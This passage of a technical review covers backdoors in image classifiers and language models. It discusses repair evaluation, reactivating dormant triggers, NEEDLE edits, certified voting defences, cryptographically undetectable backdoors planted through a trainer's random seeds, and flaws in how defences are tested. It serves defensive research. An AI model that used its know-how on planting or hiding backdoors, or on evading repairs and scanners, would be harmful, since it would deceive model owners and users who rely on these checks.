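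Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compared several repairs, giving each one 5% of the training set as clean data. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), that is 2,500 images. These are their results for BadNets:

| Repair | CIFAR-10: attack success rate | CIFAR-10: change in clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success rate | CIFAR-100: change in clean accuracy |
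|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | – | 88.9% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | −0.6 points | 1.8% | −0.6 points |
| Fine-Pruning | 2.2% | 0.0 | 3.7% | −0.6 |
| NAD | 3.8% | −6.7 | 0.9% | −9.0 |
| I-BAU | 3.6% | −2.3 | 0.8% | −4.6 |

Plain fine-tuning does surprisingly well here, but the figures are close to a best case. Song and colleagues tried each repair at several strengths or stages and, among the versions with an attack success rate of 10% or less, reported the one with the highest clean accuracy. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they can't choose a version this way. Against generated sample-specific triggers, neither fine-tuning nor NAD reduced the attack success rate to 10% or less on any of the three datasets in the main tests.

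The data trusted as clean must also be free of poisoned images, because a handful of them can ruin a repair, as the Meta-Sift tests showed.

### Reactivating the original backdoor

Zhu and colleagues suspected that a low attack success rate could mean that the backdoor was dormant. To check, they compared how different networks respond internally to triggered images, looking only at the neurons most involved in the backdoor. For each layer, let S_repaired be the similarity between the repaired network and the backdoored one, and S_clean the similarity between a clean network and the backdoored one. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

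(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean).

A value of 0 means the repaired network responds like a clean one, and 1 means it responds as it did before the repair. If S_clean is 0.4 and S_repaired is 0.85, the layer scores 0.75.

The coefficient stayed well above zero after repairs that had almost eliminated successful attacks. It was especially high for FST, which resets the network's final layer and had cut the average success rate to 2.4%, probably because the earlier layers still detected the trigger even though the new final layer no longer acted on it.

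The researchers then tested whether slightly altered versions of the original trigger would work on the repaired networks. Across seven attacks and six repairs on CIFAR-10, the repairs had cut the attacks' average success rate from 98.3% to 17.0%. With altered triggers, it rose to 93.9% for an attacker who could read the weights, and to 59.9% for one who could only send images and see the scores.

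These numbers look devastating until one sees what the same search does to networks that never had a backdoor:

| Dataset and type of network | Success on repaired networks | Success on clean networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 93.9% | 85.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet | 71.0% | 39.8% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet | 67.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 85.2% | 68.8% |

All of these figures are for an attacker who can read the weights. Much of the attack's success comes from the ordinary vulnerability of neural networks to adversarial examples. The evidence that a backdoor survived is the gap of 9 to 31 points between the two columns and the finding that networks with higher coefficients were usually easier to reactivate. Together they show that these repairs left some of the backdoor in place, though much less than one might infer from the 93.9% figure.

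### Triggers the attacker never planted

A defender who unlearns one trigger may leave others working. In March 2026, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argued that a backdoor is better understood as a region in the network's internal representation than as a response to one pattern. They estimated the direction of that region as

d = average representation of triggered images − average representation of clean images.

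In one backdoored network, shifting the representations of clean images along the direction d, without changing the images, raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. Any change to an image that produces the same shift should therefore act as a trigger, whatever it looks like.

They then looked for such alternative triggers in repaired CIFAR-10 networks. After NAD, the original triggers of four attacks worked 8% to 10% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes, but alternative triggers worked 63% to 85% of the time. After BAN, a newer repair that fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, the original triggers worked 9% to 21% of the time and the alternatives 74% to 87%. NAD had an unusually good teacher in this test, a separate network trained on the unpoisoned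 dataset. A defender who could train such a teacher could use it in place of the repaired network.

Unlearning the alternative triggers didn't help much either. On CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks on correctly labeled images containing these triggers, then searched for new ones. For three of the four attacks, the new triggers worked more than 95% of the time.

The paper's weakness is that it doesn't report the same search on clean networks. The search also fitted each alternative trigger to one image and one model, which makes the trigger hard to distinguish from an adversarial example. Abad and colleagues steered their search along d to make it use the backdoor, but an ordinary search for adversarial examples often succeeded about as well. So it is unclear how much of the 63% to 85% comes from the backdoor. The result still shows that an owner can't accept a repair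 just because the original trigger has stopped working.

Backdoors may be easier to remove from language models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted eight backdoors in the same model, with target behaviours such as switching to French or writing in capitals, then removed them one at a time. Removing one could remove others. This might eventually help against unknown triggers, but all eight triggers were strings of three random words, and removing one such backdoor might not remove a backdoor of a different kind. Work on making models forget dangerous knowledge offers a discouraging parallel. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

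### Damage that average accuracy hides

Even a repair that removes the backdoor can break something else. Song and colleagues measured this class by class. If A_c is the clean accuracy on class c, the loss for that class is

D_c = max(0, A_c before repair − A_c after repair).

With 100 equally common classes, a 50-point drop in one class lowers the overall average by only half a point, and gains in other classes can offset that.

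| Dataset and attack | Repair | Attack success rate after repair | Change in overall accuracy | Loss in the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | Fine-tuning | 1.8% | −0.6 points | 13.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | ANP | 5.7% | −1.9 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100, generated triggers | D3 | 0.05% | +0.7 | 25.0 |
| Traffic signs, generated triggers | I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.7 | 25.2 |

ANP prunes neurons that are easily disturbed, and D3 pushes the weights away from their backdoored starting point. D3 does well on the usual measures, since the backdoor almost never works after the repair and overall accuracy is higher, but in each of three runs at least one class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy.

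Each CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so the worst of the 100 classes will show some loss by chance. Chance might explain part of the 13.7-point loss after fine-tuning, but hardly a loss of 52 points. The study also measures harm only for whole classes, so it would miss damage to a smaller group, such as stop signs photographed at night.

An owner who checks only the class the attacker targeted will usually miss the class that the repair damaged most. The targeted class was the worst hit in the ANP example, but in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, it was not the worst hit in any run. Different repairs also tended to damage different classes.

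### Repairing language models

A defender who knows the trigger can sometimes cancel its effect inside the model. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) did this for image classifiers by subtracting the trigger's average effect from the representation of each incoming image, without changing the weights. In more than half of the test settings, subtracting at the best layer brought accuracy on triggered images to within 1% of clean accuracy.

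*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a permanent edit of this kind for language models. The method, NEEDLE, compares the model's average activations on triggered and ordinary prompts to get a backdoor direction b, scaled to length 1. Removing b alone can weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests, because b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse them. On one backdoored model, this raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.0 points.

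NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions. Let W be the weights that produce a layer's output, and u the part of b at right angles to all four. The edit is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

Because bᵀu = ‖u‖², the product bᵀW′ is 0, so these weights can no longer add anything along b. Their output along the refusal directions stays the same because u has no component there. NEEDLE edits the layers in order and corrects the small changes in refusal that earlier edits cause in later layers. On the same backdoored model, this limited the rise in harmful responses to 5.8 points.

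Kim and colleagues tested six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion parameters:

| Repair | Gemma: attack success rate | Qwen: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger added to ordinary prompts | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than 1% on average. The averages make its lead over fine-tuning with the trigger look clearer than it is. Fine-tuning, the simpler method, cut the success rate of four of the six backdoors to 1% or less in both models. It failed only on the two that inserted a secret key into code, which still worked at least 84% of the time. But it used general instructions, whereas NEEDLE used coding prompts to find its direction for those two backdoors. Fine-tuning on coding prompts might have closed much of the gap.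 NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests, because that behaviour looks much like the behaviour it must preserve. Those backdoors still worked up to 15.5% of the time.

All of this requires the trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether a defender could succeed without it. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which volunteers have edited to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names. Every one differs from its original, so someone could add a backdoor in the same edit.

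The researchers tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations while the model runs. They built one direction from the six questions in Anthropic's work on probes for sleeper agents, but it worked no better than random directions. No single setting switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally have the trigger.

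This is consistent with the probe's success at detection, because a signal can reveal a backdoor without controlling it. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

### Accepting or rejecting a repair

None of these repairs comes with a mathematical guarantee of removal, so the owner has to decide on test evidence. A reasonable procedure is:

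1. Before starting, keep an untouched copy of the model, set the pass marks, and reserve clean test data that the repair will not use.
2. Test the original trigger if it is known. If it fails on all of 300 varied inputs, its true success rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. With a language model, count every answer that amounts to the target behaviour, since a model may produce it in new words. If the trigger is unknown, try the repair on several kinds of planted backdoor in a similar model, and treat success as indirect evidence.
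3. Search the repaired model for other triggers, and run the same search with the same effort on comparable clean models. Reject the repair if the repaired model is clearly easier to trigger. Without clean models to compare, a high success rate is hard to interpret.
4. Compare accuracy before and after for every class or task, and reject the repair if one that matters has got much worse. For a language model, read samples of its written answers and check that it still refuses harmful requests.
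5. Repeat the trigger tests on the version that will go into use, after any fine-tuning or compression. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Min and colleagues in which apparently repaired models could quickly regain their backdoors.

Retraining is the better choice if the owner has enough trusted data and can afford the run, as is often true for a small image classifier. It is also safer when nobody has identified the trigger and a wrong output could injure someone, because the strongest repairs for language models depend on knowing the trigger. The owner first has to remove the source of the backdoor, since retraining on the same poisoned data or with the same tampered library will plant it again.

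The developer of a large language model can often avoid retraining from scratch by returning to a checkpoint saved before training on the poisoned data. Someone who downloaded the model usually has neither the training data nor the checkpoints, and should replace the model with one from a source they have better reason to trust.

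## What can be proved and what cannot

Scans and repairs do not rule out a trigger that nobody tried. A certificate does rule one out for a single prediction, provided the attacker changed no more than a stated number of training examples. Researchers can produce certificates for small image classifiers, but these allow for only a small number of changed examples. Cryptographers have proved that, in some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find.

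### Voting among separately trained networks

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates from a vote:

1. Compute a number from each training example's own content (for images, the sum of the pixel values) and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate network on each part.
3. Let every network vote on a new input, and output the class with the most votes.

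Each example is assigned to a part based only on its own content, so adding or removing one doesn't move the others. The change therefore affects one part, one network and at most one vote. Levine and Feizi also fix the order of the examples and the random seeds, so that training on an unchanged part produces exactly the same network.

Suppose 50 networks look at a road sign, and 35 vote "stop" while 15 vote "speed limit". The most that one poisoned example can do is turn a "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which cuts the lead by two. After m poisoned examples, the vote is at worst

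(35 − m) to (15 + m), a lead of 20 − 2m.

With nine poisoned examples, "stop" still wins 26 to 24. With ten, the vote is tied at 25, and the outcome depends on how the system breaks ties. The prediction therefore holds against nine poisoned examples under any tie rule. A class that started with no votes would need 18 poisoned examples to overtake "stop".

In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and its closest rival has n₂, the certificate is

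⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 35 to 15, this gives nine or ten.

An altered example counts as two changes, because altering it can remove it from one part and put it in another. So a certificate of nine changes covers nine added images but only four altered ones.

### The cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The last column below gives the number of changes against which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

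| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one network | Clean accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

No certificate can exceed k/2, so a large guarantee needs many parts, which leaves less data for each network. Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 networks with about 20 images each still vote correctly 93% of the time. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 network sees about 50 photographs, and the vote is wrong on more than half of the images, which therefore can't be certified at all.

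Nine changes are 0.018% of CIFAR-10, and protecting against them reduces clean accuracy to 70%. An ordinary network trained on clean data reached 95.6% in the Narcissus experiments, though with a different architecture. The loss of accuracy can be greater where labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a classifier of linked documents fell from about 79% to about 40% with 80 parts.

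Aggregation defenses need less compute than they seem to, because a network that sees less data can also be smaller. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained 16 narrow networks on 1.28 million reduced-size ImageNet images in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. Prediction was slower, taking 119 seconds instead of 15 for 50,000 images.

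### Better certificates

A plain vote ignores which of the two leading classes the other networks would prefer. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) has every network vote again between those two. Suppose 20 networks vote "cat", 15 vote "dog" and the other 15 are spread thinly over eight classes. The plain result survives changes to only two networks. If 12 of the networks that chose neither leading class prefer "cat" to "dog", "cat" wins the run-off 32 to 18, and that result survives changes to six. An attacker could also try to change which classes reach the run-off, but in this example that would require changing at least seven networks.

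Rezaei and colleagues also trained 32 networks on each of 50 parts and averaged their outputs within each part. This took 32 times as much training computation, but it certified 51.8% of CIFAR-10 test images against 18 changes, whereas Levine and Feizi had certified half of the images against 9. On MNIST, with 16 networks per part, the method certified 69.7% of images against 400 changes and 44.8% against 500.

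Even the improved certificates fall short of known attacks. Narcissus alters 25 CIFAR-10 images, and each altered image counts as two changes. The best result that Rezaei and colleagues report against 50 changes certifies 20.5% of test images. Voting may well stop Narcissus more often than that, since a certificate assumes the worst possible poison, but nobody can prove it from the vote.

Guarantees are much larger when the attacker can change only labels. Each network can then learn general features from all the images and needs labels only for its own part. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 wrong labels, with a clean accuracy of 89.0%. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many wrong labels it takes to change each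 network's vote. Earlier work assumed that one was enough. In the paper's best CIFAR-10 result, the guarantee with ten parts covered 26.5% more wrong labels than the guarantee with 1,000 parts did under the old assumption. The exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks. Neither label guarantee covers BadNets, because it also adds a mark to the training images.

For general poisoning, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe voting among models trained on separate parts of the data as the state of the art. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, voting among the most data-efficient learners comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. A constant factor can be large, so useful gains may still be possible.

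### When the input carries a trigger

A certificate applies to the exact input the system receives, including any trigger. If a stop sign with a sticker gets a vote of 35 to 15, nine or fewer poisoned examples could not have changed the answer. But the sticker might also cause a clean network to misclassify the sign, and the certificate would then apply to a wrong answer. For this reason, Wang and Feizi say that voting protects against backdoors only if the trigger doesn't work without poisoned data.

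The published percentages also come from images without triggers. A triggered image may split the vote more evenly and get a smaller certificate, or none. An owner can calculate the certificate for each input as it arrives and send inputs with close votes to a person.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) proves something stronger, that a prediction stays the same when an attacker changes up to R training examples and also alters the test image by a limited amount. One version adds random noise to the test image before the networks classify it. With N parts, the attacker can affect at most a share R/N of the networks, and the noise limits what a small trigger can do to the rest. In its simplest form, the combined limit on how far the attacker can shift any class's probability is

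δ = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_noise.

With 100 parts, five changes and a noise limit of 0.1, δ is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. The attacker can lower the leading class's score by up to 0.145 and raise its rival's by the same amount, so the prediction is safe if the lead is more than 0.29.

The altered image has to stay very close to the original. One set of MNIST tests allowed a total change of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to change a single pixel by a fifth of full brightness, far less than the change made by the mark in BadNets.

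### Why large language models remain out of reach

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. To certify a prediction against 250 added documents, a developer would need at least 501 models that all agreed on it. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. If those tokens were split evenly among 501 models, each would get about 520 million. At the same 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original.

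Generated text adds another problem because a vote on the fifth token assumes that the first four are fixed, and an attacker who changes the first token changes the context for all later votes. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) deals with this by certifying tokens in order and taking the smallest certificate so far. It also separates the guarantee that no token changes from the guarantee that the attacker cannot bring about a particular harmful output. The first is stricter than most users need, since an answer that starts with "To" instead of "You" can be just as good.

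The test of the second guarantee used a model with 1 billion parameters that chooses which software tool to call. The 50,000 fine-tuning examples were split among 500 copies of the model. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to obtain a different valid tool call. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, versus 40% for the model without fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one GPU, versus 0.3 seconds for a single model, but running the copies in parallel on 500 GPUs could remove most of the delay.

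Guarantees for free text were weaker. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences among 20 copies of each of three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With a plain vote, an average of about six tokens of an answer were guaranteed not to change if one example was changed, and an average of at most half a token if nine were changed.

The vote did better against an actual attack than these certificates guarantee. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, far more than any certificate covers, the attack's highest success rate fell from 48.9% on a single model to 5.7% on the ensemble. These results apply only to fine-tuning. Every copy starts from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in all of them and could make them all vote the way the attacker wants. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the problems that remain open.

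### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A certificate assumes that whoever trains the model is honest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked what a customer can check when the trainer may be the attacker. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves loans. The firm could plant a backdoor and charge applicants for tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

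To define "undetectable", imagine that the bank receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, and runs a test that answers "backdoored" or "honest". The test's advantage is

|P(answers "backdoored", given a backdoored model) − P(answers "backdoored", given an honest model)|.

A test whose result doesn't depend on the model has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in a reasonable time (formally, polynomial in the size of the model) has an advantage close to 0. In the black-box version, the test can only run the model on inputs and read the outputs. In the white-box version, it also has access to the architecture and all the weights.

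The black-box result holds for any classifier, and digital signatures help explain it. Publishing the test for a valid signature does not help anyone produce one without the private key. If triggers are as hard to produce as valid signatures, the bank can try inputs for years without finding one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

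Someone who reads the weights may be able to detect this backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the part of the model that recognises triggers. Fine-tuning may not remove it. They prove that a trainer can build such a backdoor so that further training by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights, leaves the network unchanged.

The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer runs the declared program on the declared data but hides an exploitable pattern in the supposedly random numbers. Detecting this pattern would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one type of network, that problem is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions),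 which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For the other type, which uses the common ReLU function, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a small group of fully connected nodes hidden in a large random graph.

### From one hidden layer to modern networks

Today's image classifiers have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. In May 2026, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, adapted the ReLU version to two widely used architectures, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer (ViT). They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. Each backdoor made the network mistake one chosen class for another. These are five of the 16 cases:

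| Network and change of class | Trigger success, clean network | Trigger success, backdoored network | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, one blood cell type to another | 19% | 96% | 98%, 98% |
| ResNet18, deer to horse | 64% | 90% | 94%, 89% |
| ResNet18, tissue background to debris | 53% | 85% | 93%, 84% |
| ViT, one blood cell type to another | 0% | 89% | 99%, 99% |
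| ViT, car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95%, 94% |

The abstract describes the loss of clean accuracy as negligible, which is fair for most of the ViT cases. ResNet18 lost between three and nine percentage points in six of its eight cases, and a customer who had agreed on a minimum accuracy might well notice. In several cases the trigger also worked most of the time on a clean network, so the backdoor added little beyond what an ordinary adversarial example could do.

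The researchers tried pruning, fine-tuning, limiting extreme weights, adding noise to the weights, and two scanners that reconstruct triggers. Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 backdoors, which is unsurprising because each trigger was made for a single source class. Some other defences did better than the paper's summary suggests. In one tissue case, limiting extreme weights cut the trigger's success rate from 88% to 35%, close to the 27% on a clean network.

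That Eggen and colleagues' change is undetectable is a conjecture. The 2022 proof doesn't cover it, because that proof compares two known distributions of random weights, and nobody has a mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces. Eggen and colleagues argue that no practical test could distinguish their change from learned structure if the tester has no clean model to compare with and can't train one. The change survived seven defences, which is some evidence for their argument, but none of those defences was designed to detect this particular change.

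*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a proof for deep networks, under tighter conditions. The first layer must have fixed random weights and compress the input, and the later layers must keep small changes small and large changes large. The backdoored and honest models are then so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to distinguish them. A typical trigger is a small change to the input that has a large effect, but here the secret lets the trainer find very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. Such pairs of inputs exist for honest models too, and the dishonest trainer's advantage is being able to find them.

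Bogdanov and colleagues also report that the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 has a weakness, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the secret can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the ones the backdoor provides, so the attacker gains little from the backdoor, even though it is still undetectable.

### Defending without finding the backdoor

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano and colleagues, examines when a defender can win a game against an attacker who plants a backdoor. The attacker alters a function so that it gives a different output on a trigger and behaves normally almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, which gives the defender a chance because the attacker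 can't pick an input that suits the attack.

Whether a model can be defended against backdoors depends on the class of functions it could belong to. If computing time is unlimited, defending a class is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits on computing time, defence is sometimes easier than learning, as with small decision trees. However, it is impossible for classes rich enough to allow obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but reveals nothing about how it works. Large neural networks may well be that rich. But known methods for obfuscation this strong are far from practical, and a network produced by ordinary training is not an obfuscated program. This result therefore rules out a universal defence but does not show that any particular trained network is indefensible.

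Another approach removes the backdoor's effect without detecting anything. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues rely on known structure in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function with no constant term, such as f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂. Then for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

To evaluate the input (2, 3), the defender picks a random r, say (5, −1), and queries the model on the sum, (7, 2), and on r. The outputs are 20 and 7, and their difference, 13, is the correct value for (2, 3). It doesn't matter if (2, 3) is a trigger for which the model would have output 50, because the defender never queries it. A random query could still hit another trigger, so the defender repeats the process and combines the results.

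The proof covers linear functions, polynomials and some functions with a simple description in terms of frequencies. The method works even if the backdoor is undetectable, and it doesn't require access to the weights. But nobody knows an equation that relates the correct label of one photograph to the labels of others, so the method doesn't yet apply to image or language models.

The 2022 paper offers a less demanding version for triggers that change the input only slightly. The defender averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. This guarantees that any two inputs within a chosen distance of each other get nearly the same output. An attacker who knows the distance can use a trigger that exceeds it, and increasing the distance makes the model less accurate.

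### Randomness the trainer did not choose

Training that plants the white-box backdoors of 2022, or those of Bogdanov and colleagues, differs from honest training only in its random numbers, so a customer can block both by controlling those numbers. A proof that the trainer ran the declared program on the declared data is not enough if the trainer also picked the seed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies: the customer supplies the randomness, the trainer proves that it came from a fair source, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate it together.

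Two parties can generate a seed together as follows:

1. The trainer picks a long random number and publishes its hash.
2. The customer picks another random number and publishes it.
3. The trainer reveals the first number, the customer checks it against the hash, and both use the sum as the seed.

The trainer has to commit to its number before seeing the customer's, so neither party can control the sum. If the trainer refuses to reveal its number, the customer should treat the check as failed. Otherwise, the trainer could keep restarting until it got a seed that suited it.

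The customer still needs proof that the declared program turned this seed into the delivered weights, which takes a lot of computation to produce for large models. Such a proof would also expose the backdoor of Eggen and colleagues, because the attacker adds it after ordinary training has finished. Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit, which is that the remedy suits a customer who knows exactly which program to run and is only renting computers. A customer who pays for expertise lets the trainer design the program, and a dishonest trainer can put the backdoor in it.

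### What the theorems leave open about poisoning

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is true of a detector meant to catch every backdoor a dishonest trainer could plant. The result does not show that backdoors from poisoned web pages or mislabelled images are undetectable, because an attacker who poisons data controls neither the training program nor the random numbers, and the constructions in these proofs depend on controlling at least one of them.

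The 2022 paper suggests that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably fail its definition of undetectability, because spectral signatures can detect some of them. That argument looks weaker since Qi and colleagues designed poison that a spectral-signature filter mostly misses. But a backdoor is undetectable only if every efficient test fails to detect it, so evading one filter, or even all the published ones, is not enough. Nobody has proved that ordinary poisoning meets this standard, or that a good enough test exists.

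Defenders also have more options against poisoning. The poisoned examples are usually in the training data, and practical scanners have found many such backdoors in finished models. An honest developer can also split the training data into partitions, train a separate model on each, and have the models vote on each prediction. Even if the poison is undetectable, it can't alter a certified prediction unless it exceeds the certified number of changes to the training data.

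## Judging whether a defence works

When Tran and colleagues tested spectral signatures, the filter usually removed all but a few of the poisoned images. In the hardest of Qi and colleagues' tests, it removed only a tenth. Both results can be right, because a defence's score depends on the attacks, data and networks in the test. Anyone relying on a defence needs to know how its designers tested it and what they left out.

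### What 183 papers tested

In their November 2025 review, Abad and colleagues examined how defences were tested in 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on the tiny images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues write that 73% of the defences were tested *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which fits poorly with their own finding that most defences were tested on three datasets.

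The attacks were old as well, with the newest of the five most popular dating from 2021. Most used visible triggers and wrong labels. A typical paper tested one to five attacks. Only nine of the 183 papers reported any measure of the attacks' stealth, and about 5% reported the defence's running time.

Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The share was around 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. These figures contradict their introduction, which says that researchers almost never test defences this way. The count is the better evidence, but it shows only whether a paper considered such an attack, not how hard anyone tried to break the defence.

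### Rerunning the defences

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They used three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K) and four image classifiers (three convolutional networks and one vision transformer). The five attacks were BadNets, blended triggers, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is an adversarial pattern that works on many images. They tested poison rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, with unpoisoned data for comparison, but Narcissus could not reach the higher rates because it poisons only one class. The number of defences is given as 16 in the abstract and 15 in the main text.

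Few defences did well on more than one dataset. These are averages for five of them at a poison rate of 1%:

| Defence | CIFAR-100: attack success rate | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet: attack success rate | ImageNet: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |
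| BadExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | 57.3% | 76.8% |

Meta-Sift, which picks out a small clean subset of the data, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet. It kept the attack success rate near zero and clean accuracy between about 66% and 80% on all four networks. But on CIFAR-100 its clean accuracy was only 9% to 13%, and with a fifth of the data poisoned the attacks succeeded 68% of the time. Results from only one of these datasets would therefore mislead an assessor about how well Meta-Sift works.

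The ImageNet result is also a meaningful test of Meta-Sift only against BadNets, blended triggers and WaNet, because AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time on that dataset even with no defence.

PDB, in which the defender plants a harmless trigger of their own, had the best results on MNIST, with clean accuracy of about 99% and attack success below 10%. On ImageNet, it did not finish within ten hours. Results also depended on the type of network. On CIFAR-100, the Trap and Replace defence cut attack success to about 7% on one convolutional network, but only to about 51% on a vision transformer.

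Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its published default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably understates how well several of the defences can work. Developers could tune a defence to their own data, but not to an attack they don't know about.

### What a low attack success rate leaves out

The I-BAU result on ImageNet shows why a defence can't be judged by its attack success rate alone. After the repair, the attack success rate was 0.9%, but the network classified only 2.1% of clean images correctly. The repair had stopped the backdoor by destroying the classifier. Picking one of the 1,000 classes at random would give an even lower attack success rate, 0.1%.

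NAD's clean accuracy of 0.1% is what a network would score if it gave every image the same label. Such a network has an attack success rate of 100% if that label is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise, so an average of 50% carries no information about the backdoor.

The attack's success rate before the defence is applied also matters. Narcissus did not work on ImageNet even without a defence, so a paper that reported only the rate afterwards could wrongly credit a defence with stopping it. Abad and colleagues found that many papers omit the rate before the defence.

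Tests on unpoisoned data are important because most models that go through a defence probably have no backdoor, so their owners get nothing in return for any lost accuracy. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, the four networks averaged about 80% accuracy with no defence, 68% with NAD, 40% with I-BAU and 13% with Meta-Sift. Most of the surveyed papers did not discuss this loss.

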